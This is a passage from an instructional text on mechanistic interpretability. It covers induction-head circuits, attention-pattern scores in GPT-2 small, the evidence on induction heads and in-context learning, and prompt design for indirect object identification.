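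Comparing the K-composition score of a pair of heads with its values earlier in training can help. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked these scores during the training of a two-layer model. In the later stages, the scores fell between the future induction heads and the first-layer heads that weren't becoming previous token heads.

The calculation itself is easy to get wrong. Elhage and colleagues originally reported that their two-layer model had significant K-composition with only one first-layer head. They later found a bug in their code for speeding up products of these matrices. Moving a matrix from the front of a product to the back preserves the trace and the non-zero eigenvalues, and the code assumed that it preserves the Frobenius norm too, which it doesn't. The faulty score happened to respond very strongly to induction and to filter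 out other kinds of composition. The corrected figure still shows K-composition with the previous token head, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. To use the shortcut safely, calculate the squared norm as a trace,

$$\lVert XY\rVert_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(X^\top X\,YY^\top).$$

### The version that uses positions

The circuit can also find B by computing its position. In this version, the first head is a duplicate token head. At the last A, it attends to the first A and copies that token's position, 0, into a spare block of the stream. The second head adds one to that position to form its query, attends to position 1, and copies B. This is Q-composition, because the first head's output enters the second head's query. Nanda and the problem set both call this method pointer arithmetic, after the programming technique of calculating with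 memory addresses.

Adding one to a position is easy when the model encodes positions as sines and cosines, because it only requires rotating each sine-cosine pair by a fixed angle. The duplicate token head is harder to build, because every token matches itself at least as well as it matches an earlier copy. The problem set's solution adds a second term to the attention score that penalises attending to the current position.

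This version is difficult in models whose values contain no position information, such as those that Elhage and colleagues trained and those that use the popular rotary method. GPT-2 adds its position embeddings to the stream, so either version could occur there. (Nanda notes that rotary models might reconstruct positions from the rule that tokens attend only backwards, but offers this as a theoretical possibility.)

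A student can start to tell the versions apart by checking where the early head attends. On A B C A, a previous token head attends from B to the first A, and a duplicate token head attends from the last A to the first. A stronger test is to remove the early head's output at one position at a time. If the circuit uses K-composition, removing the output at B destroys the match, while removing it at the last A leaves the match intact. With pointer arithmetic, the results are reversed.

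Chance may decide which version a model learns when both are possible. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied attention-only models that add sinusoidal positions to the residual stream. They built circuits from a few elementary matrices, including one that matches identical tokens and one that shifts a position back by one. The K-composition version shifts in the first layer and matches in the second, while pointer arithmetic does the reverse. When several circuits could solve a task, the random starting weights determined which one the model learned, with sharp boundaries between the regions that favoured each. The setup was simplified, but the result is a reason to check each model instead of assuming it uses the textbook version.

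### From hand-written weights to trained ones

The problem set has students write weights for a 16-dimensional residual stream and heads whose queries and keys have four or eight dimensions. They first build a head that matches tokens, then one that attends to its own position, then one that attends to the previous position, and finally the full circuits. A correct answer can look quite different from the published solution, because applying the same rotation to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can change every entry without changing the head's behaviour. Teachers should therefore mark the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$, which the rotation doesn't change.

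The next step is to multiply out the same matrices in a trained attention-only model. TransformerLens includes attention-only models with one to four layers. If a previous token head and an induction head form the circuit, the induction head's full OV matrix, $W_UW_{OV}^1W_E$, should copy by having each token raise its own score. The matrix $M$ should match by giving each token's highest score to positions that come after an earlier copy of that token.

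Both matrices are too large to compute all at once, so students should keep them as products of thin matrices and calculate a few hundred rows or columns at a time. In the OV matrix, they check whether the largest entry in each source token's column is on the diagonal. In $M$, they check each current token's row instead, because the softmax works on one query at a time and scores in different rows aren't comparable. By chance, the diagonal entry would be the largest 1 time in 50,000. Checking whether it is among the top five or ten entries instead allows for near-duplicates, such as the same word with and without a capital.

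Elhage and colleagues preferred to summarise each matrix by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own score, and a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The non-zero eigenvalues of a product $XY$ are the same as those of $YX$, so for a head of width 64 they can be computed from a 64 by 64 matrix. All the induction heads in their two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the OV matrix and the K-composition term. They considered whether this was circular, since they had first noticed these heads for their high K-composition. But the composition score does not measure sign, so the positive eigenvalues are separate evidence.

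Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token copies itself. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the second token lowers its own score. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so they show copying on average, and checking the diagonal entry by entry shows the exceptions.

Neither check shows that the first head attends to the previous token, because both matrices leave out positions. Students have to confirm this from the first head's attention pattern, and they usually also check the second head's induction score on repeated random tokens.

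### Mistakes to watch for

TransformerLens treats vectors as rows, so the K-composition product is $W_{QK}^1(W_{OV}^0)^\top$. The hand-built model is a good test case for transposition errors. If a student accidentally transposes the induction head's $W_{QK}$, the last A attends to the position whose current token matches A's own previous token, C. That is position 2, so the model predicts C instead of B.

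The term "QK circuit" refers to two different matrices. Elhage and colleagues use it for the matrix with a row and a column for each token, while Nanda uses it for the smaller $W_{QK}$ and calls the larger one the full QK circuit. Checking the diagonal only makes sense for the larger matrix, because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning.

The induction head is the later of the two heads. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread calls it the actual "induction head" to distinguish it from the previous token head, and Nanda calls the pair an induction circuit. *The Transformer Cookbook* uses "induction head" for the task that a whole transformer performs, so a theorem about induction heads may be about that task rather than an attention head.

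The induction head uses the previous-token head's output through K-composition, which is easy to mistake for V-composition because the previous-token head copies a token. That token, A, only directs the induction head's attention. The circuit predicts B, whose identity comes straight from its own embedding. If the two heads used V-composition, the circuit would predict A. In the hand-built model, the V-composition product $W_{OV}^1W_{OV}^0$ is exactly zero because the induction head's values never read the previous-token block.

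## Finding heads from their attention patterns, and how patterns are misread

A student who builds an induction circuit by hand knows what each head does, but the 144 heads in GPT-2 small are unlabelled. The quickest way to sort them is to look at where each one attends.

### Reading a pattern plot

An attention pattern is a square grid with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ holds $A_{ij}$, the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$. Each row adds up to 1, but columns need not. The cells above the main diagonal are zero because the causal mask stops a position from attending to later tokens. The top-left cell is always 1 because the first token can attend only to itself. If the filled triangle is at the top right, the plot is transposed.

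CircuitsVis, the viewer in TransformerLens' exploratory notebook, draws one such grid per head and lets the reader select a token to see where it attends. BertViz, an older viewer, prints the text twice side by side and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. The lines are easy to follow in a short sentence, but the grid is better for seeing regular patterns across a long text.

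To bring out such patterns, students again use a block of random tokens repeated once, where any regularity must come from position or from the repeat. Take the block "lamp seven green jump", which has length $n = 4$, and number the eight positions from 0. The second "seven" is at position 5, and three kinds of head attend from there to different places:

| Head | Attends to position | Token there | Distance back |
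|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | lamp | 1 |
| Duplicate token | 1 | seven | $n = 4$ |
| Induction | 2 | green | $n - 1 = 3$ |

On the grid, each kind of head produces a stripe parallel to the main diagonal. A previous token head's stripe lies just below the diagonal and runs the whole length of the text. The duplicate-token and induction stripes start at the second copy, and the induction stripe is one cell to the right of the duplicate-token stripe. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a study of small transformers trained on a synthetic copying task, shows the same pattern on 16-token sequences. First-layer heads attended one place back, and second-layer heads attended seven places back in the second half of each sequence.

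### The three scores

Each score is the average attention along one stripe. For a block of $n$ tokens repeated once, with positions 0 to $2n-1$, they are

$$\text{previous} = \frac{1}{2n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{2n-1} A_{i,\,i-1}, \qquad \text{duplicate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n}^{2n-1} A_{i,\,i-n},$$

$$\text{induction} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=n}^{2n-2} A_{i,\,i-n+1}.$$

Adding a start-of-text marker shifts every token by one position but leaves the distances between tokens unchanged. The induction sum stops one position early because the last token's target lies in the second copy. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses this form with $n = 50$ and averages it over 40 sequences.

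The easiest mistake is to use $n$ where the induction score needs $n-1$, so the score measures duplicate-token heads instead. A small replication project described in the blog post *induction heads* contained this mistake, yet it was still reported to recover all five of GPT-2 small's published induction heads. The automated tests passed because they used the same wrong formula. The error was found only when the formula was being explained in the documentation and the worked example didn't fit. The corrected project has a test that puts all the attention on the duplicate-token stripe and checks that the induction score is zero. Students can write similar tests for all three scores, using made-up patterns, before they load a model.

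Published definitions can cause the mistake too. Olsson and colleagues describe attention "back to the tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats", which, taken literally, is a distance of $n+1$. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* defines the "prefix matching score", the usual name for the induction score, as attention from the second A to the first A, which is the duplicate-token score. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) measures both stripes but calls the duplicate-token one "anti-induction", a name other researchers use for heads that attend like induction heads but lower the score of the token they attend to. Because the names are inconsistent, comparing results requires checking the distance in each formula.

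A smaller error comes from averaging a whole diagonal of the grid, as the notebook's code does. The diagonal at distance $n-1$ has $n+1$ cells, and its first cell is the attention from the last token of the first copy to the first token of the sequence. Nothing has repeated yet, but many heads attend heavily to the first token anyway. With the notebook's $n = 100$, this cell adds at most 0.01 to a score. With $n = 10$ it could add 0.09, so it is safer to select the rows of the second copy before averaging.

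### What GPT-2 small's heads score

Wang and colleagues computed the scores on 100 random tokens repeated once, to check heads they had already found in the IOI circuit. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the highest previous-token scores. Heads 3.0 and 0.1 were among the top three for duplicate tokens, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction.

In the blog post's corrected run, which used ten sequences with blocks of 32 tokens, the highest induction scores were:

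| Head | Induction score |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.927 |
| 7.10 | 0.897 |
| 6.9 | 0.887 |
| 5.1 | 0.856 |
| 7.2 | 0.810 |
| 10.7 | 0.545 |
| 10.1 | 0.498 |
| 9.9 | 0.489 |
| 9.6 | 0.474 |
| 5.0 | 0.445 |

A replication should show the same gap after the fifth head, but the top five heads may be in a different order. For example, *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) ranks head 5.1 first.

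No single threshold separates high scores from low ones. In the notebook's run on two sequences, head 2.2 has a previous-token score of 0.482, while head 0.1, one of the model's strongest duplicate token heads, has a duplicate-token score of only 0.132. The baseline also depends on the block length. A head that spread its attention evenly would get an induction score of about 0.007 with blocks of 100 tokens and about 0.05 with blocks of 14. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) used blocks of 8 to 20 tokens and treated scores around 0.1 as noise.

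### The word at a position and the information stored there

A head attending to a word reads the residual stream at that position, where earlier layers may have written other information, so the attention pattern alone doesn't show that the head is using the word itself. TransformerLens' notebook gives the example of a full stop, which may hold a summary of the sentence before it.

In a clearer case, the IOI circuit's induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went". The verb is irrelevant to the answer, but the previous token heads have also stored information about the first "John" at its position.

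Changing one kind of information at a time shows what such a head passes on. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads with their outputs on other sentences. When the other sentences had different names in the same positions, the logit difference hardly changed. When they altered the position information, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs. So these heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John", which can't be determined from their attention patterns alone.

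### Heavy attention to the first token

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Each row of an attention pattern must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its attention somewhere, often on the first token. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* shows head 5.1 doing this on repeated random text. The head attends mostly to the start-of-text marker during the first copy, when there is nothing to match, and its attention moves to the induction stripe during the second.

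A student who leaves out the start-of-text marker may see strong attention to "When" and conclude that the head tracks the start of a clause. The student can check this by adding the marker or putting another word first. If the attention moves to the new first token, the head wasn't responding to "When".

Attention to the first token may also have little effect because the value there is small. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) corrects for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector and rescaling the row to add up to 1:

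$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert}{\sum_{m\le i} A_{im}\,\lVert v_m\rVert}.$$

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token, whose value vector has length 1, and 0.1 on a name, whose value vector has length 20. When each attention weight is multiplied by the length of its value vector, the first token's share is 31% and the name's is 69%. Someone who saw only the raw pattern could think the head was doing almost nothing.

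### Two heads that attend to the right name

The direction of a value vector can't be inferred from its length. At END, the name mover 9.9 and the negative name mover 10.7 attend to "Mary" in much the same way, but 9.9 raises the name's logit and 10.7 lowers it. In TransformerLens' notebook, the direct effect of 10.7 makes the wrong name about seven times as likely relative to the right one.

Direct logit attribution distinguishes the two heads because it measures how much each head's output raises the logit for "Mary" relative to "John". For a more general answer from the weights, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, multiplied out the OV circuit of 10.7 for the whole vocabulary, using the first MLP's output in place of the plain embedding. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token put its own logit among the ten that fell most.

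The two patterns are so similar because head 10.7 attends to earlier copies of whatever token the model is about to predict, and then lowers that token's score. By layer 10 the model is about to predict "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary".

This probably also explains why 10.7 ranks sixth in the table of induction scores, at 0.545, even though its effect is the opposite of an induction head's. On repeated random tokens, the real induction heads in layers 5 to 7 have already raised the next token's logit, so 10.7 attends to that token's first copy and lowers the logit again.

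### Averages that hide the pattern

Averaging over all the heads in a layer can hide a strong head, so the average is hard to interpret without checking the heads individually. Head 6.9 has an induction score of 0.887, but if the other eleven heads in layer 6 scored zero, the layer's average would be 0.07. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* averages its patterns over the nine heads in each layer, but it also reports every head's score, and these scores show that the heads within a layer had all learned the same role.

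Averaging over prompts causes a different problem when the same position has different roles in different prompts. Suppose a head always gives the indirect object 0.6 of its attention and S1 0.1, and the indirect object comes first in half the prompts ("When Mary and John") and second in the other half ("When John and Mary"). Averaging by position gives 0.35 for each of the two name positions, which hides the difference in attention. Averaging by role (IO, S1, S2) recovers the 0.6 and the 0.1.

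Even then, an average of 0.5 could come from a head that splits its attention evenly in every prompt or from one that gives all of it in half the prompts and none in the rest. Plotting one point per prompt distinguishes the two cases.

### One sentence or one kind of text

On a single IOI prompt, a head with strong attention from END to "Mary" could be attending to the indirect object, to the first name, or to position 2. Swapping the two names in the opening clause distinguishes the indirect object from the other two, and adding words before "When" distinguishes the first name from position 2.

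Repeated random tokens have a similar weakness when every block has the same length. With $n = 50$, a head that always attended 49 places back would get a perfect induction score without matching any tokens. Chen and colleagues ruled this out by varying the block length. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* describes another good design, which places the pair A B and the later A at random among other random tokens. To measure induction with this design, a student would have to score attention to B instead of to the first A.

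Tests on random tokens can also miss a head. Wang and colleagues found that head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 in IOI sentences, but it does not stand out on the random-token test for duplicates. On ordinary web text it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to an earlier copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* studies heads in Llama-2-7b that attend to the last token of a multi-token concept, and the usual induction score isn't designed to find those either.

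Evidence from one task can make a head seem more specialised than it is. Researchers first called head 10.7 a negative name mover because they had seen it act on names. McDougall and colleagues then studied it on ordinary text, sampling from the 5% of predictions where it had the largest effect. In 80% of the sample, the head suppressed a token that the model was about to copy, such as "Adobe" in a passage about passwords or "Beijing" in one about universities.

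### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about how much attention explains before anyone had described induction heads. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with an attention layer, trained on tasks such as text classification and question answering. The attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of which words mattered. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace could also shuffle the weights, or find a very different set, and get nearly the same prediction. They argued that if quite different weights lead to the same prediction, the original weights can't be the reason for it.

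Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each input. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a trained model doesn't have this freedom. They first replaced the learned weights with equal ones. This made little difference on some of the datasets, so the attention weights couldn't explain the predictions there. They then trained whole models to keep the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, but the new weights were less useful than the original ones in a simpler classifier. They concluded that attention can provide an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

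Both sides have a point that applies to GPT-2 small, although neither paper studied a model like it. Jain and Wallace were right that a pattern alone doesn't show that the prediction depends on it, but researchers can test that dependence in a trained model. For example, *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* blocks selected heads from attending to the speech input by setting those scores to minus infinity before the softmax, then compares the rise in transcription errors with the rise from blocking random heads in the same layers. The softmax shifts the blocked attention to other positions, so the test measures the combined effect of losing the speech input and attending more to everything else.

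Across 500 samples, Wang and colleagues found that the more a name mover head attended to a name, the further its output pointed towards that name, with a correlation above 0.81. This supports a claim like "9.9 copies Mary because it attends to Mary", but the support depends on measuring the head's output as well as its attention pattern.

### Scores that use only attention

The induction score measures only the QK half of a head, and researchers still disagree about whether that is enough. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that it is, citing an earlier pruning experiment in which nearly every head contributed some copying ability. It concludes that a copying score separates induction heads from the rest less cleanly than the induction score does.

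That is a good argument against using a copying score alone, but not against using it as a second test. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for both attention and copying, and counted a head as an induction head if it was in the top 5% on both. About 51 heads passed each cut-off, but only seven passed both. Chance would give two or three, so the properties are related. Still, most of the heads with the highest attention scores were not among the strongest copiers. The 5% cut-off is arbitrary, and a looser one would let more heads through.

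Chen and colleagues found evidence both for and against relying on attention scores. They looked for the training examples that most help an induction head to form, and tested their choices by retraining small models with those examples repeated. Examples chosen only by their effect on the head's attention worked less well than examples chosen by their effect on how much the head raises the copied token's logit. But when they followed one head in a 14-million-parameter model through training, its attention-based induction score rose and fell with the damage from ablating it. The score was therefore a good guide to when that head was forming, though it would not have shown whether some other head was raising or lowering the copied token's logit.

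The blog post tests the causal role of GPT-2 small's five highest-scoring heads by zero-ablating all five. This raised the loss on the second copy from 0.71 to 5.31, while ablating five other heads in layers 8, 9 and 11 raised it only to 0.91. An earlier comparison used heads from layers 0 to 2, and ablating those raised the loss by 553%. These early heads aren't induction heads, but the induction heads depend on early layers for their keys, so a fair comparison needs heads from later in the model.

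## How much in-context learning induction heads explain

GPT-2 small needs its induction heads to continue repeated text. Students often draw the much broader conclusion that induction heads are the mechanism of in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to use the text in its prompt to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. Continuing repeated text is one kind. Another is learning a task from examples, as when a model reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" and answers "Cairo". No head can copy "Cairo" from that prompt, because the word isn't in it.

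Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers, and they called their evidence preliminary and indirect. How well the hypothesis has held up depends largely on how one measures in-context learning.

### Two measures

The more familiar measure is few-shot accuracy. The experimenter puts several worked examples in the prompt and counts how often the model answers a new case correctly. Olsson and colleagues instead compared the loss at two places in a long text,

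$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50},$$

where $L_{500}$ is the average loss on the 500th token and $L_{50}$ the average loss on the 50th. A more negative score means that the extra context helped more. They preferred this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour. Later papers often reverse the sign, and some change the formula. Chen and colleagues, for example, subtract the average loss over the first 50 tokens, so their values aren't comparable with the original ones.

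In the 2022 experiments, the improvement was about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) in nearly every model with more than one layer, so these models gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The improvement was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. Olsson and colleagues listed the similar improvement across model sizes as an unexplained curiosity. It is also a reason not to use this improvement to measure few-shot ability, since a two-layer model can learn far fewer tasks from examples than a 13-billion-parameter one.

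### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with at least two layers, the improvement from context rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a visible bump. They called this the phase change. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier. Induction heads would cause both changes, but anything else that formed in the same window could also have contributed. Apart from the runs that varied the dataset, all the models also saw the same tokens in the same order.

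A second experiment changed the architecture so that induction heads no longer needed a previous token head. These "smeared key" models mix each key with the one before,

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier.

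The third kind of evidence was ablation. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all of the improvement from context. Olsson and colleagues kept later heads' attention patterns fixed during these ablations, so the results exclude what a previous token head contributes by changing where an induction head attends. They ran no ablations on their large models because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than model size.

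They rated each kind of evidence for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase change | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation | Strong | Medium | None |
| All arguments together | Strong | Medium | Medium |

The "medium" rating for large models is based on correlation. The weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, received overall ratings of strong for both kinds of small model and medium for large models.

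Olsson and colleagues also searched the 13-billion-parameter model for induction heads that did more than copy. One helped translate between English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current one, such as a month followed by an animal. Both heads also passed the test on repeated random tokens. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more abstract work, but a few chosen heads can't show how much of that work induction heads do. The main alternative Olsson and colleagues considered was that many kinds of composing heads form during the phase change, and that kinds other than induction heads matter more in large models.

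### Interfering with training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the phase change in a two-layer attention-only model. The model received two labeled images, then a third image from the same class as one of them, and had to output the matching label. The labels were random in each sequence, so the model had to use the context. It first learned to guess between the two labels, then jumped to 99.99% accuracy as induction heads formed. By controlling activations to hold parts of the computation fixed throughout training, the researchers traced the jump to three components that each developed smoothly. One of these copied the label to the output, a step that earlier researchers had assumed was easy.

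They also found that ablating one head at a time can be misleading. Accuracy stayed at about 98% when they removed the strongest induction head, and also when they kept that head and removed every other head in the second layer. A student who ran only the first ablation might conclude that the head hardly matters. The task's design makes matching and copying the natural solution, so the task could show only how induction heads form and share work.

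### Heads that carry the task

Ablations in larger models at first seemed to extend the 2022 claim to few-shot accuracy. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B on abstract patterns. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores lowered performance substantially, while ablating the same number of random heads lowered it by at most 5.8% on the tasks with two possible answers.

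Some of those heads may also have been function vector heads, which carry a representation of the task itself, such as "give the capital". To find function vector heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples, so that it no longer demonstrates the task, and replace the head's output with the average. A head scores highly if this replacement makes the correct answer more likely.

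Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small. They took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the rest they overlapped by 5% to 15%. But the scores were related, since function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating many induction heads will therefore also remove some function vector heads.

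Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of the two kinds of head by ablating induction heads while leaving the top function vector heads intact, and vice versa. In models above a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks about as much as ablating random heads did. Ablating function vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably. The two kinds mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, so the small models that students usually work with can mislead them about larger ones.

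When they measured the loss at positions 50 and 500 instead, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as the models got larger. The same ablations therefore support opposite conclusions about which heads matter for "in-context learning", depending on the measure.

Induction heads might still be needed during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores earlier, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They conjectured that induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

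### Copying words and copying meanings

Translation is different because the model has to carry over a word's meaning without copying its tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes token induction heads, the kind in the classroom exercise, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names. To find concept induction heads, the paper uses names that span several tokens and tests whether a head's output just before a name begins raises the probability of the name's second token. A head that does this probably carries information about more than the next token.

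The next experiment had four models copy or transform lists of words, with one kind of head ablated at a time. With its token induction heads ablated, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense tokens, but it could still mostly translate words and produce synonyms and antonyms. Ablating concept induction heads impaired those three tasks but not nonsense copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because either kind of head is enough for that. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

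With 32 token induction heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. Llama-3-8b, after a similar ablation, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. A student who tested only whether the model preserved the meaning could miss that it had failed to copy the text exactly.

Concept heads and function vector heads also do different jobs. Moving concept heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one made the model give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Moving function vector heads' outputs between translation prompts changed the output language but kept the meaning. Counting concept heads as induction heads would make the broad claim easier to defend, but the evidence for it would then no longer concern the circuit that students build by hand.

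### Training a model to copy less

Ablating a trained model can't show whether it needed induction heads to learn other skills. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) studied this by training two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. They trained one normally, and for the other they ignored the loss on any token that had already appeared after the same preceding token, which removed the direct reward for induction. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss. A third model, trained for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens excluded at random, was as good at copying as the normal one, so the reduced training signal alone doesn't explain the results.

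They tested the models on 34 tasks that require producing an answer instead of copying one, with five examples per prompt. In some tasks, the right answer can still appear in the prompt because another example happens to share it, so they repeated the test without such examples.

| Accuracy (%) | Normal training | Reduced copying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
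| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| All 34 tasks, answer excluded from examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Three sentence-level tasks | 39.2 | 9.4 |
| Three sentence-level tasks, answer excluded | 4.7 | 18.1 |

The two models had similar averages across all 34 tasks but differed greatly on the sentence-level ones. The normal model did much better on those until the answer was excluded from the examples, which suggests that it had mostly been repeating labels. The second model did better in that test, but this doesn't prove that it understood the tasks better, because excluding the answer also makes any copied label wrong. Both models began to improve on the 34 tasks at about the same point in training.

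The reduced-copying model never went through the phase change, and its loss-based score got worse during training. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only tokens that induction couldn't predict. On those tokens, the normal model's score showed no sudden jump, and the two models' scores didn't differ significantly. The 2022 measure therefore mostly tracks copying, at least in these models.

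The second model still developed function vector heads, which is evidence against a strong version of the stepping-stone conjecture. A weaker version could still be true, because the model also kept some weak induction heads. The main comparison used only one random seed per model, though a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

This result also changes how to interpret a more recent experiment by Chen and colleagues. They removed or repeated the training examples that most influence induction heads in Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters, and found that induction scores and the loss-based score rose and fell together. They called this direct causal evidence for the 2022 hypothesis, while allowing for hidden confounders. The influential examples were highly repetitive, and often came from LaTeX or XML. Removing them leaves a model less repeated text from which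 to learn copying, and the loss-based score mainly rewards copying, so the experiment supports the narrow claim much better than the broad one.

Even when in-context learning is measured by prediction loss, a model may use a mechanism other than induction. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, each with its own probabilities for which symbol follows which. Models trained on many processes learned a form of induction that estimates those probabilities from the context, while models trained on few learned to recognise the process and recall its probabilities from their weights.

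### Tasks that do depend on induction

Recent ablations in larger models leave little doubt that induction heads matter for tasks that require exact copying. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 random words followed by a repeat of one from the middle, then measured the probability of the word that had followed it earlier. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, this probability fell from 0.42% with one induction head ablated to 0.02% with 100 ablated. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, it fell from 4.3% to 1.4%. Llama-3.1-8B hardly favoured that word to begin with, so the test could show little about its induction heads. But when Llama and Qwen had to recite lists of 14 letters after seeing examples, ablating induction heads hurt both models' performance more than ablating random heads.

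Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found a group of three to six heads necessary for induction in each model tested, up to 7 billion parameters. But the three largest models scored only 1% to 5% on the synthetic A B ... A test before any ablation, so their results concern a behaviour they seldom showed on that test.

Increasing induction activity doesn't necessarily improve few-shot learning. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* describes training models with up to a billion parameters on extra snippets of repeated random text. The snippets increased induction activity in the smaller models but didn't reliably improve few-shot accuracy. On 19 short tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the normally trained models lost 15% to 23% of their accuracy when their top induction heads were ablated. Many of these tasks involve selecting something from the prompt,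 and the ablation didn't exclude function vector heads, so these figures don't show how much induction alone contributed.

### What a teacher can say

A teacher could say that induction heads continue repeated text and, in small attention-only models, also account for most of the drop in loss later in a long context. Larger models still use them for exact copying, but when the answer to a few-shot task isn't in the prompt, other heads usually matter more. If a student asks whether models need induction heads to develop those other heads, the teacher can answer that this is unknown, because nobody has yet trained a language model without any induction heads to test it.

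## Designing the prompts and the score for indirect object identification

The induction exercise can run on random tokens, but the IOI exercise needs sentences in which only the repeated name reveals the answer. Most mistakes a student makes in building these sentences cause no error message and produce believable numbers.

### Templates and name order

One of Wang and colleagues' templates is "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", where B is the subject and A is the indirect object. The names come from a list of 100 English first names. With the answer A at the end, the names follow the pattern BABA. Swapping the first two names gives ABBA, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

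If every prompt followed ABBA, a model could get them all right by copying the first name. Using both orders equally often reduces that rule's accuracy to 50%.

The two names in a pair should also be the answer equally often. According to TransformerLens' notebook, a bias in GPT-2 small's final layer norm raises the logit of "John" by 1 relative to "Mary". This raises the score by 1 when John is the answer and lowers it by 1 when Mary is, so the effect cancels if both cases are equally common.

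The notebook uses four opening clauses twice each, with a different name repeated each time. These are the logit differences:

| Names, in order | Second name is the answer | First name is the answer |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary | 3.34 | 3.20 |
| Tom, James | 3.80 | 2.71 |
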